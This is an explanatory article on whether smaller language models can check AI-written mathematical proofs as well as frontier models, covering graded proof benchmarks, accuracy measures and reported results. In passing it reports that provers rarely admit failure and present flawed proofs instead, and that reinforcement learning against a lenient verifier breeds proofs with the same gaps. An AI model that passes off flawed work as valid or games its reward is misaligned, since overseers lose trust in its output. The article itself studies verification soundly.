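# Do AI-written mathematical proofs need frontier models to check them, or can smaller verifiers do it?

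## What does checking a proof involve, and why might a smaller model be enough?

A mathematical proof is an argument that shows why a statement must be true. Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, now write long proofs. In 2025 several systems produced gold-medal-level solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Newer models have settled open research problems.

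AI-written proofs need to be checked for mistakes. Expert readers are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use a second language model instead. The model that writes a proof is the *prover*, and the model that judges whether the proof is valid is the *verifier*. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of its day, is the obvious choice of verifier but is expensive to run. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that frontier models are not essential if smaller ones get suitable prompts.

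### Right answers, wrong proofs

Most mathematics tests for language models use a program to compare the model's final number with a key, without checking the argument. But Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that a correct answer is necessary for a correct solution but not sufficient. For example, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

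The gap between correct answers and valid proofs can be large. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had former olympiad contestants grade more than 5,000 proofs written by language models. On a set of 112 problems with known answers, three models scored similarly when only the answer counted. When the proof also had to be valid, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 fell by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof. The models said they could not solve the problem in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions.

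Many problems have no answer to look up in any case. "Prove that there is no largest prime" is one.

### A flawed proof, checked well and badly

Here is a short example. The notation a ≡ b (mod n) means that n divides a − b.

> **Statement.** For every whole number n > 2, the equation x² ≡ 1 (mod n) has an even number of solutions among 0, 1, …, n − 1.
>
> **Proof.** If x² ≡ 1 (mod n), then n divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1). So n divides x − 1 or n divides x + 1, which means x ≡ 1 or x ≡ −1 (mod n). These two solutions are different because n > 2. Hence there are exactly two solutions, and two is even.

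A careless checker notes that the factorisation is right, that 1 and −1 solve the equation, that they differ when n > 2, and that two is even, then concludes that the proof is correct. Nearly every remark in that review is true, but the checker has repeated the one bad inference along with the good ones.

A careful checker will find the error in the second sentence. A *prime* number that divides a product must divide one of the factors, but a composite number may divide the product without dividing either factor. For example, take n = 8 and x = 3. Then x² − 1 = 8 = 2 × 4, and 8 divides the product but not 2 or 4. So 3 is a solution that the proof misses, and so is 5. Since there are four solutions modulo 8, the claim of "exactly two" is false and the proof is invalid.

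The statement itself is true, because each solution x can be paired with n − x, and the two are never equal when n > 2. This makes the error harder to catch, since a checker who tests the conclusion finds nothing wrong. Testing the bad step on the first few cases does not help much either. There are exactly two solutions for n = 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the step first fails at n = 8.

A third way to review this proof is the most tempting for a good mathematician. The checker notices the four solutions modulo 8, thinks of the pairing argument, sees that the count is still even, and passes the proof. The checker's mathematics is right, but its verdict is wrong because it has graded its own proof instead of the one it was given. Naik and colleagues found that an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, did much the same with a flawed olympiad proof. One of the prompts they tried against such errors forbids the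 verifier to fill in gaps. Another tells it to look for conclusions that do not follow, and lists the step from "true for each prime dividing n" to "true modulo n" among the common errors.

A reader can't tell from a bare verdict of "invalid" whether the checker examined the proof carefully or rejected it for something irrelevant, such as its layout. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that models do very well when they merely guess whether a proof is correct, but significantly worse when they must justify the verdict in detail.

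### Prose and formal proofs

The example is a *natural-language proof*, written in ordinary mathematical prose and symbols. Almost all published mathematics takes this form, and so do most model-written proofs in the studies of verifiers. The alternative is a *formal proof*, written in a language such as Lean so that a small program can check every step mechanically.

*Formal Proof* (Hales, 2008) explains that traditional proofs leave out routine steps and assume a great deal of shared background. In a formal proof, every inference goes back to the axioms, with no appeal to intuition. A program checking a formal proof would reject the bad step in the example, because nothing justifies the claim that n divides one of the factors.

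Writing a proof in a formal language makes it longer. In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) compared the prose and Lean versions of one recent result, the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The prose proof has about 13,000 words and seventeen labelled statements (theorems, lemmas and so on). The Lean version has at least 910 declarations, which are the nearest equivalent to labelled statements. Software can translate prose into formal language, but Naik and colleagues judge that it still has trouble with the breadth and ambiguity of real proofs. A person or a model therefore still has to check a large body of proofs in prose.

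### Why checking ought to be easier than finding

Most people expect following a solution to be easier than coming up with one. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes this intuition precise.

Finding a factor of 30,031 takes some searching, but if a friend suggests 59, a single division shows that 30,031 = 59 × 509, so the number is composite (a product of two smaller whole numbers). The number 59 is a *certificate* that 30,031 is composite. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a procedure can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a procedure can *solve* that quickly without a certificate. Cook (2022) explains in *The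 P versus NP Problem* that most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ, which would make checking easier than solving for some problems, but nobody has proved that they do.

In a letter to John von Neumann, Gödel (1956) asked how quickly the best possible machine could decide whether a given formula has a proof of n symbols. If the number of steps grew only like n or n², he wrote, a machine could take over the mathematician's mental work on yes-or-no questions. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, notes that the letter can be read as the first formulation of the P versus NP question. A formal proof is an excellent certificate because, although it may take years to find, a simple program can check it in time that grows modestly with its length.

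The hope is that the same holds for language models. The prover has already done the searching and the verifier only has to follow the argument, so perhaps the verifier can be a much weaker model.

### Where the argument runs out

I would not lean on the theory very hard, and Cook's own text contains the reason.

He writes that a fast way of finding formal proofs would reduce the search for *intelligible* proofs to the search for an algorithm that recognises them. Such an algorithm exists for formal proofs, but nobody has one for proofs written in prose, and a language model is a fallible substitute. The theory also concerns the running time of procedures that never err, so it doesn't help predict how often a model with 20 billion parameters will misjudge a page of number theory.

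Missing steps make proofs hard to check in practice, and mathematicians have always left some out. Hales points to Euclid's first proposition, where the construction needs two circles to meet but no axiom guarantees that they do. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, quotes Saunders Mac Lane's view that a proof in practice is a sketch, detailed enough to make a formal translation routine. So when a prover writes "by a standard argument the bound extends to all n", the verifier has to reconstruct that argument before it can judge the line. That requires some proving, and the wider the gap, the more of the prover's skill the verifier needs.

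Under Schleicher's (2024) working definition, a proof is a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader, so how wide a gap it may leave depends on the reader. DeDeo and Duede offer a test case, a faulty proof of Euclid's theorem on primes. Suppose N is the largest prime. Multiply all the numbers up to N, add one, and call the result M. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is prime. But M is larger than N, which is a contradiction.

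They mark "therefore M is prime" as an error. The inference is invalid in general, since N = 5 gives M = 121, which is 11 × 11. But a generous reader could defend the step, because the argument has assumed that no prime exceeds N. Under that assumption, a number with no prime factor up to N has no prime factor smaller than itself. The text doesn't show whether the writer had this in mind.

Written rules help graders judge omissions consistently. Dekoninck and colleagues told their graders which omissions to tolerate, and pairs of graders then agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two people read. Most of the disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, so for competition problems, at least, differing views on how much detail a proof needs seem to be a smaller problem than missed errors. For research-level claims, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) includes an audit form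 that requires the checker to list any minor details it supplied to fill gaps. If the proof is invalid, the checker must name the earliest decisive failure and explain why later steps do not repair it.

### Smaller in what sense?

People mean at least three things by a "smaller" verifier, and they come apart.

A "smaller" model is usually one with fewer parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to give a model its abilities. Naik and colleagues compared four models of 20 to 122 billion parameters with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were frontier models at the time. All four smaller models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them, but open-weight models can also be very large.

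Verifiers also differ widely in price. Dekoninck and colleagues paid $117.77 to have GPT-5 judge a set of 292 proofs, and $3.79 for Qwen3-235B, about a thirtieth as much. Qwen3-235B was the cheapest verifier with a listed price, but at 235 billion parameters it is far from tiny. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lighter version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, cost $86.95, nearly as much as o3.

The last meaning is less *reasoning effort*, which is how much intermediate text a model may generate before it answers. The same model can be a weak or a strong verifier depending on this setting. Pandit and colleagues had models mark individual proof steps, and scored them out of 100 on a measure that rewards both accepting good steps and catching bad ones. GPT-OSS-120B scored 61.46 at low effort and 74.64 at high effort. GPT-OSS-20B, with a sixth of the parameters, scored 70.93 at high effort, well above the larger model's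 low-effort score. We can therefore learn little about the effect of size from a comparison that leaves out the effort setting.

### What the verdict is for

A verifier can err by passing a flawed proof (a *false acceptance*) or by failing a valid one (a *false rejection*). Which error is worse depends on how the verdict is used.

When the verdicts go into a **benchmark score**, whether a smaller verifier is enough depends on how good the prover is. If 10 of a prover's 100 proofs are valid, a verifier that misjudges 10% of valid proofs and 10% of flawed ones will accept 9 of each, nearly doubling the prover's score to 18%. If 90 are valid, the score falls to 82%, because the verifier rejects 9 valid proofs and accepts only 1 flawed one. When about half are valid, the two kinds of error nearly cancel. GPT-5.4 gave complete solutions to 49% of the research-level problems in *IMProofBench* (2025),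 and this hypothetical verifier would have scored it at 49.2%, despite misjudging one proof in ten.

False acceptances do more harm in **training**. In reinforcement learning, a prover writes many attempts, the verifier's verdict serves as the reward, and the kinds of proof that earn reward become more common. If the verifier consistently misses some kind of gap, training will produce more proofs with that gap. A false rejection mostly wastes an attempt, though a verifier that rejects nearly everything gives the prover little to learn from.

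A third use is **choosing among several attempts** at one problem. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had verifiers pick the best of 16 proofs. The proofs chosen by a naive correct-or-incorrect judge averaged 2.48 points out of 7, and those chosen by the paper's own finer-grained grader averaged 4.14. Always choosing the proof with the highest human grade would have averaged 4.62. Accepting a flawed proof does harm whenever it displaces a valid one. Rejecting a valid proof does no harm if another valid one remains, but on a hard problem where only one attempt succeeded, it loses the solution.

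Finally, a verifier can **screen claimed results**, such as a proposed proof of an open conjecture. If other people will build on whatever passes, a false acceptance is the more serious mistake, because the error spreads into later work. If the verifier only decides which manuscripts a mathematician reads first, a false acceptance wastes an afternoon or a week of that mathematician's time, while a false rejection may leave a correct proof unread.

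## How is a proof checker tested?

To measure how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake, researchers need proofs whose validity they already know. They collect problems, have language models write proofs, and pay mathematicians to grade them. They then run the verifier on the same proofs, without access to the grades, and count how often its verdicts differ from the mathematicians'.

### Six sets of graded proofs

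Dekoninck and colleagues built the Open Proof Corpus, Ma and colleagues built ProofBench, and Pandit and colleagues built Hard2Verify. Naik and colleagues tested their six models on ProofBench and on two other collections of olympiad proofs, IMO-GradingBench and ProofArena. VerifierBench, a newer collection from *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), goes beyond olympiad mathematics, with problems from university examinations, textbooks and a college contest.

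| Test set | Problems | Proofs and provers | Graders | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Proof Corpus (2025) | 1,010 contest problems, about 84% at school level | 5,062, by o4-mini, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-235B, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | 13 former IMO contestants or near-qualifiers | Correct or incorrect |
| ProofBench (2025) | 145, from six contests held in 2022–2025 | 435, by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 | 5 experts with olympiad or Putnam experience | Score from 0 to 7 |
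| IMO-GradingBench (2025) | Olympiad level | 1,000, by language models | Human experts | Score from 0 to 7 |
| ProofArena (2025) | Olympiad level | Several per problem, by language models | Human experts | Correct or incorrect |
| Hard2Verify (2025) | 80 recent olympiad and Putnam problems | 200, by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 | 52 annotators, 35 with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field | Each of 1,860 steps correct or incorrect |
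| VerifierBench (2026) | Undergraduate to doctoral qualifying-exam level | 888, by several leading models | Experts with PhD-level training | First fatal error, recoverable errors, written analysis |

Grading is slow. For Hard2Verify, an annotator spent an average of 90 minutes on each solution, and each review took another 63 minutes. Every solution went through three reviews, and the work took more than 500 hours in total.

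This keeps the sets small, and the number of valid proofs smaller still. The rates that Pandit and colleagues publish imply that only 42 of their 200 solutions are valid from start to finish. For Claude Sonnet 4, only 4 of 72 solutions were valid. GPT-5 accepted 36 of the 42 valid proofs and GPT-5-mini accepted 34, so the gap of almost five percentage points between them is a difference of two proofs.

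None of the sets is a random sample of what models write. Dekoninck and colleagues aimed for problems that models solve about half the time, and added harder ones when the success rate on national contests reached about 65%. Of the resulting proofs, 43% were valid. Kong and colleagues selected the proofs themselves for difficulty. They had a 35-billion-parameter model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge each proof several times, and kept plausible proofs on which its verdicts disagreed. This saves experts from spending time on easy cases, but it lowers every verifier's score compared with a random sample. The effect is probably largest for Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which is also one of the verifiers tested. The same score on VerifierBench and the Open Proof Corpus therefore means different things.

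Human graders may also have help from language models. After the first several hundred proofs, graders for the Open Proof Corpus saw lists of possible issues written by o4-mini. Kong and colleagues showed their experts several model-written reviews, with instructions not to trust them, and the Hard2Verify annotators could use language models as aids. A tired grader might pass an error because no model flagged it, and verifiers would then score better for missing the same error. To check for this effect, Dekoninck and colleagues compared how often o4-mini agreed with the Open Proof Corpus graders before and after the lists were introduced, and found no significant difference. This is reassuring about the average proof, but the comparison would not reveal a few subtle errors that everyone missed.

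An easier way to make a test is to take correct proofs and add errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), choosing errors meant to lose a set number of points. Two experts then graded the 48 resulting solutions. This method lets researchers control which errors appear and how serious they are. Pandit and colleagues avoided it because planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make on their own. I think their objection is strong when the goal is to test whether a verifier can check *AI-written* proofs, and that proofs with planted errors are more useful for finding out which kinds of error a verifier overlooks.

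### Which error counts?

A verdict on the whole proof is the simplest label, but two of the sets also record where the proof goes wrong.

Pandit and colleagues had annotators mark every step under a strict standard. A step that relies on an earlier mistake is itself incorrect. If step 1 claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps are incorrect, although the addition in step 2 is right. If a prover writes that a case "follows similarly", the annotator has to confirm that it does. The annotators marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as incorrect, and one incorrect step makes the whole solution invalid.

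VerifierBench's graders instead separated *fatal* errors, which invalidate the whole argument, from *recoverable* ones, which a small correction would fix. One of the proofs concerns the old result that, among closed curves enclosing a given area, the circle is the shortest. In step 5 the prover mixes up two sign conventions for the direction perpendicular to the curve, an easily fixed error that the expert marked as recoverable. In step 9 it argues that any shortest curve must have constant curvature and therefore be a circle, and concludes that the circle is shortest. The expert marked this step as fatal, since the argument requires that a shortest curve exists and the proof never shows this.

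A verifier that spotted the sign slip and missed the real problem would have received full credit on a test that required only the first error. ProcessBench, an influential test set that Zheng and colleagues published in 2024, is such a test. Most of its problems also had a single final answer, and many were easy. Its best *process reward model*, a model trained to score each step of a solution, scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify. High scores on ProcessBench are therefore weak evidence that a verifier can check proofs by recent models.

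### The measures

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure when the classes are uneven. On Hard2Verify a verifier could reject every solution unread and be right 79% of the time. Researchers therefore start from two separate rates:

> TPR = valid proofs accepted ÷ all valid proofs
>
> TNR = flawed proofs rejected ÷ all flawed proofs

TPR and TNR stand for "true positive rate" and "true negative rate". There are two common ways to combine them into one number:

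> Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) ÷ 2
>
> Balanced F1 = 2 × TPR × TNR ÷ (TPR + TNR)

Balanced accuracy is the ordinary average of the two rates, and balanced F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one. A verifier that rejects everything gets a balanced accuracy of 50% and a balanced F1 of 0%. Llama-3.3-70B came close to the opposite extreme when asked to find the first error in Hard2Verify solutions. It accepted 97.6% of the valid solutions but found the error in only 1.3% of the flawed ones, which gave it a balanced accuracy of 49.4% and a balanced F1 of 2.5%.

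The choice matters a good deal for comparisons between large and small verifiers. On VerifierBench, Kong and colleagues report a TPR of 95.2 and a TNR of 38.7 for GPT-OSS-120B, so that

> balanced accuracy = (95.2 + 38.7) ÷ 2 = 67.0
>
> balanced F1 = 2 × 95.2 × 38.7 ÷ (95.2 + 38.7) = 55.0

For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning effort, "xhigh", the rates were 78.9 and 73.3. Because these are close together, both averages come to about 76. The same verdicts therefore put the smaller model 9 points behind on one average and 21 points behind on the other. Naik and colleagues use balanced accuracy, the more forgiving of the two, when they put smaller models within about 10% of the frontier. Kong and colleagues print the same rates for Intern-S2-Preview-35B as for GPT-OSS-120B, which may be a copying error. The two models' results on a stricter measure differ slightly but show the same lopsided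 pattern.

Two papers use "false negative" in opposite senses. Kong and colleagues mean a valid proof that the verifier rejects, while Naik and colleagues mean a flawed proof that it accepts. Both uses are defensible, because the verifier can be seen as testing for validity or, like a medical test, for something wrong. But a reader comparing the two papers may well mistake a lenient verifier for a strict one. The term "F1" can also mislead. In most of machine learning, it combines TPR with the share of accepted items that are genuine, and does not use TNR.

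Language models also give different answers on different runs. Naik and colleagues ask for three verdicts on each proof with the same prompt, and define

> self-consistency = proofs with three identical verdicts ÷ all proofs

If a verifier accepts a proof with probability p on each run, three runs will all agree with probability p³ + (1 − p)³, which is 73% when p is 0.9 and 25% when p is 0.5. Unanimity becomes less likely with more runs, so self-consistency figures based on three runs are not comparable with figures based on seven. Self-consistency also doesn't measure accuracy, since a verifier that accepts every proof is perfectly self-consistent.

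When graders give points instead of a verdict, the usual measure is the mean grading error, also called mean absolute error. For n proofs, where the expert gives proof i the grade yᵢ and the verifier gives it gᵢ,

> mean grading error = (|g₁ − y₁| + … + |gₙ − yₙ|) ÷ n
>
> bias = ((g₁ − y₁) + … + (gₙ − yₙ)) ÷ n

Without the absolute values, errors in opposite directions cancel, so the bias shows whether the verifier is generous (positive) or harsh (negative). Ospanov and colleagues rely mostly on a third measure, quadratic weighted kappa. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. It then compares the total with the total expected by chance if each grader gave the same mix of grades but assigned them independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

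### What is an acceptance worth?

Suppose a verifier has just accepted a proof. How likely is the proof to be valid? Neither average answers this, because the answer depends on the *base rate*, the share of submitted proofs that are valid in the first place. If that share is b, and all rates are written as fractions, then

> share of accepted proofs that are valid = b × TPR ÷ (b × TPR + (1 − b) × (1 − TNR))

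Here is what the VerifierBench rates would mean for 1,000 submitted proofs:

| | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.5-xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| **100 valid, 900 flawed** | | |
| Valid proofs accepted | 95 | 79 |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 552 | 240 |
| Share of accepted proofs that are valid | about 15% | about 25% |
| **800 valid, 200 flawed** | | |
| Valid proofs accepted | 762 | 631 |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 123 | 53 |
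| Share of accepted proofs that are valid | about 86% | about 92% |

When only one proof in ten is valid, an acceptance from either model is weak evidence that a proof is valid. At that rate, three quarters of the proofs that GPT-5.5-xhigh accepts are flawed.

This calculation is quicker with odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the proof is valid by TPR ÷ (1 − TNR), which is about 1.6 for GPT-OSS-120B and 3.0 for GPT-5.5-xhigh. If the odds start at 1 to 9, a verifier needs a factor of 9 to bring them to even. Raising TNR helps far more here than raising TPR. Even if GPT-OSS-120B accepted every valid proof, its factor would still be only 1.6.

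If 800 of 1,000 proofs are valid, rejections become the less reliable verdicts. GPT-5.5-xhigh would reject 169 valid proofs and 147 flawed ones, so more than half of its rejections would be wrong. GPT-OSS-120B would reject 38 valid proofs and 77 flawed ones. It would judge 839 proofs correctly, compared with 778 for the larger model, though this is only slightly better than the 800 it would get right by accepting every proof. Someone who has a strong prover and wants to avoid losing valid proofs might still reasonably prefer the smaller model.

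These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. Kong and colleagues chose their proofs to be hard to judge, so both models should do better on ordinary submissions. The calculation also holds TPR and TNR fixed as the base rate changes, but in practice a higher share of valid proofs usually comes from a better prover, whose remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### Changing the test without changing the verifier

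A verifier may work from the problem and the proof alone, or it may also have a *reference solution*, which is a known correct proof, or a *marking scheme*, which lists what earns and loses points. Ma and colleagues tested six models with each of these, with both and with neither. With neither, o3's scores were off by an average of 1.68 points out of 7. A reference solution cut this error to 1.33, a marking scheme to 1.07, and the two together to 0.96. With neither, all six models graded too generously, by 0.9 to 2.6 points.

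The marking scheme also narrowed the gap between models. DeepSeek-R1's error was 1.16 points larger than o3's without help, but only 0.23 points larger with the scheme. So a study that supplies marking schemes will tend to find that the choice of verifier matters less. Part of this improvement is a little artificial, however, because the human graders had worked from the same schemes. A verifier that sees the scheme therefore learns something about how the graders were thinking, as well as about the mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, and the experts judged them reasonable in about 85% of cases.

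Ospanov and colleagues found that most models graded proofs better when given a reference solution and marking scheme, but some smaller ones, including GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, did worse. These models' grading often didn't follow the reference solution and included made-up content instead. Without the reference solution and marking scheme, no model scored above a kappa of 0.53.

Naik, Pandit, Kong and their colleagues all gave the verifiers they tested only the problem and the proof. This is harder than checking a proof with a reference solution, and more realistic for new mathematics, where nobody has a reference solution yet.

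A second choice is where to draw the line between valid and flawed proofs. Naik and colleagues count a proof as valid only if it scored 7 out of 7, then repeat the analysis on IMO-GradingBench with 6 also counting as valid. This changed balanced accuracy and self-consistency for most models. For example, one ProofBench marking scheme deducts a point if a solution never uses the fact that two roots of a polynomial are different. A strict verifier that rejects a proof with only this flaw is right if valid means 7, while a lenient one that accepts it is right if 6 also counts.

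VerifierBench has a similar difficulty. Kong and colleagues say that a recoverable error doesn't necessarily invalidate a proof, but their scoring instructions count a proof as correct only if it has no errors, recoverable or not. If the instructions are taken literally, a verifier that notices a harmless sign slip and passes the proof has falsely accepted it. Some of the low TNRs on VerifierBench may come from this rule rather than from verifiers failing to notice errors.

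The third choice is whether to grade only the verdict or also the reasons, since a verifier can reject a flawed proof for a bad reason. In Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues measured something similar by deriving both the verdict and the location of the first error from the models' step-by-step marks. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but correctly located the first error in only 68%. For GPT-OSS-20B the figures were 77% and 42%. The difference may not matter to a developer who only wants to filter out bad proofs, but it matters to anyone who wants to repair the proof or train a prover on the criticism.

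*Meta-verification* means checking a verifier's reasons as well as its verdict. Kong and colleagues automate it by giving GPT-OSS-120B the verifier's review and the expert's notes. The model only has to compare the two, not judge the proof afresh, and it matched human assessments 96.7% of the time. A review scores 1 point if its verdict is correct and it identifies all the right errors. It scores 0.75 if it finds the first fatal error but misses lesser ones or adds a few minor false complaints, 0.5 if it rejects a flawed proof for largely the wrong reasons, and 0 if its verdict is wrong.

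Across eleven verifiers (counting GPT-5.5 at two effort settings as two), this scoring lowered TNR by an average of 12.3 points and balanced F1 by 9.0 points. TPR hardly changed, since a verifier that accepts a valid proof has no errors to describe. Balanced F1 fell from 76.0 to 64.9 for GPT-5.5-xhigh and from 55.0 to 47.9 for GPT-OSS-120B. These lower figures are still generous, because a rejection for the wrong reasons earns half a point. GPT-OSS-120B is also both the grader and one of the verifiers being tested, which could bias the results in its favour, but the effect is probably small because it grades using the expert's notes.

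### How often do the human graders agree?

Every one of these scores treats the human label as the truth, so no verifier can be measured more precisely than the graders themselves.

On the Open Proof Corpus, where pairs of judges agreed 90.4% of the time, Dekoninck and colleagues work out how often a single judge is wrong. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each errs independently with probability p, then

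> (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904, which gives p ≈ 0.05

So a perfect verifier would match about 95% of the labels given by a single judge. GPT-5, a model from 2025, matched 90.8% in their evaluation, only about four points lower. But the 95% figure assumes that the two judges make mistakes independently, which is doubtful, because a flaw in a proof that is subtle enough to fool one judge is more likely than average to fool the other. When both miss it, they agree and nobody notices, so the judges' true error rate could well be higher than 5%.

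Labelling errors distort test results more when one class is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proofs are valid and graders misjudge 5% of each kind. They will pass 95 valid proofs and 45 of the 900 flawed ones. A perfect verifier accepts only 95 of these 140 proofs, so its measured TPR is 68%. Sets with few valid proofs therefore need especially careful labels, and the three rounds of review behind Hard2Verify seem worthwhile.

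Agreement is lower on the 0-to-7 scale, as expected with eight possible scores. For ProofBench, more than one expert graded 41% of the proofs, and their scores differed by at most a point 87.5% of the time. They settled the remaining differences by discussion. The two experts who graded the spoiled USAMO solutions gave exactly the same score 58% of the time and were within a point 85% of the time, with a mean difference of 0.62 points and a kappa of 0.76. No model that Ospanov and colleagues tested reached this level of agreement, even with a reference solution and marking scheme.

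Two experts whose grades differ by one point agree closely enough for partial credit, but they may still disagree about whether the proof is valid. If a proof needs a 7 to count as valid, an expert who gives it 6 has called it flawed, even if the other gave it 7.

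## How far behind are smaller models when used as they come?

The simplest way to compare verifiers is to give a smaller model and a frontier model the same ordinary prompt and take each one's first answer, without tailoring the prompt to the model, training the model for the task or combining several of its verdicts. Naik and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind in April 2026. Their frontier models were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and their smaller models were GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B, where the number before "B" gives the parameters in billions.

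Each model checked the proofs using three prompts from earlier work. With the IMOBench prompt, the model gives an analysis and a verdict with almost no other guidance. With GIMO, it must strictly check every step, and with ProofBench7pt it works through a general grading rubric. Averaged over all proofs and the three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort.

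Naik and colleagues describe this as a gap of about 10%, but it means the weaker verifier makes nearly twice as many mistakes. Given 100 valid and 100 flawed proofs, a verifier with a balanced accuracy of 76.6% makes about 47 mistakes, and one with 87.7% makes about 25.

The choice of prompt mattered more than the choice of model in at least one case. The GIMO prompt made the models reject many valid proofs, and it cut the balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2 at high effort by 27.3%, the largest drop for any model. Naik and colleagues suggest that a verifier reading one step at a time may miss how the proof as a whole resolves an apparent problem. Because of this drop, an average over three prompts understates what GPT-5.2 can do with a prompt that suits it, and the true gap between the best frontier verifier and the smaller models may be wider than 10%.

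Ma and colleagues also found that the same wording can help one model and hurt another. A stricter instruction reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's mean grading error from 1.34 to 1.23 points out of 7, but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.10. They still consider wording much less important than the choice of model. However, they tested different wordings only on verifiers that had a reference solution and a marking scheme, which leave the wording much less influence on the grade.

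### Mostly a failure to reject

Smaller models lag mainly because they accept too many flawed proofs. In the comparison by Naik and colleagues, smaller and frontier models differed by an average of 13.3 percentage points in false acceptance but only 1.1 points in false rejection. The extra false acceptances alone lower the smaller models' balanced accuracy by 13.3 ÷ 2, or about 6.7 points, which is nearly the whole average gap.

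Pandit and colleagues saw the same pattern among the 29 models they tested on Hard2Verify in October 2025. As verifiers get weaker, the share of correct steps they accept rises slowly towards 100%, while the share of incorrect steps they catch falls towards zero, because weak verifiers accept most steps whether or not they are correct. GPT-4.1, for example, accepted 98% of the correct steps and caught 14% of the incorrect ones.

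Smaller models are also less self-consistent. Naik and colleagues found differences in self-consistency of up to about 25%, more than twice the largest gap in accuracy. Even Qwen3.5-122B, the most consistent of the smaller models, was about 7.6% behind Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort, which was the least consistent frontier setting but also the most accurate. Naik and colleagues suggest the difference arises because frontier models get more training after the initial stage, which tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives, but this is a guess because the companies don't publish the details.

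More reasoning made every model more consistent. The main results include both frontier models at low and high reasoning effort, but omit high effort for the smaller models. When Naik and colleagues tested the smaller models at high effort on a subset of 400 proofs, both accuracy and self-consistency improved. So part of the published gap comes from limiting how much the smaller models reasoned.

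### Judging a proof and finding its error

On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7% when judging whole solutions and GPT-OSS-20B had 83.9%, a gap of 5.8 points. Pandit and colleagues also asked each model to identify the first incorrect step. GPT-5 scored 70.6% and GPT-OSS-20B scored 46.1%, a gap of 24.5 points.

Much of the wider gap came from how the question was asked. When asked to name the first bad step, GPT-OSS-20B wrongly flagged a step in 20 of the 42 error-free solutions. When asked to mark every step in turn, it found fault with only 4 of the same 42. Taking the first error from these step-by-step marks raised GPT-OSS-20B to 66.4% and GPT-5 to 76.7%, narrowing the gap to 10 points. The gap in balanced F1 was still 18 points because the smaller model remained much weaker on the flawed solutions.

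Gemini 2.5 Pro, a frontier model at the time, had similar trouble. It scored 52.5% when asked directly for the first error and 66.1% when its step-by-step marks were used instead, slightly below GPT-OSS-20B. A small model's poor score at locating errors may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model's mathematical ability.

Size didn't predict much in this test either. GPT-OSS-20B matched GPT-OSS-120B on whole solutions and beat Claude Sonnet 4 (78.2%) and Qwen3-235B (79.4%). Within the Qwen3 family, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.6%, the 14-billion 74.6% and the 32-billion 67.9%. The set had only 42 valid solutions, too few to conclude that smaller Qwen models are better, but there is no sign of a steady gain from size.

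Scores depended on whether a model reasons at length before it answers. Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-72B answer without reasoning at length, and they scored between 57% and 61%. Qwen3-8B reasons at length first and scored more than 16 points higher than any of them, though it has only about a ninth as many parameters as Qwen2.5-72B.

### Proofs beyond the olympiads

VerifierBench, which Kong and colleagues published in July 2026, is much harder for every model. They ran each verifier four times on every proof, at its highest reasoning effort, and averaged the results. In the last column of the table, a rejection earns credit only to the extent that the verifier's reasons match the expert's.

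| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1, verdict only | Balanced F1, reasons checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.5-xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 70.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.5% | 55.2% | 68.9 | 58.5 |
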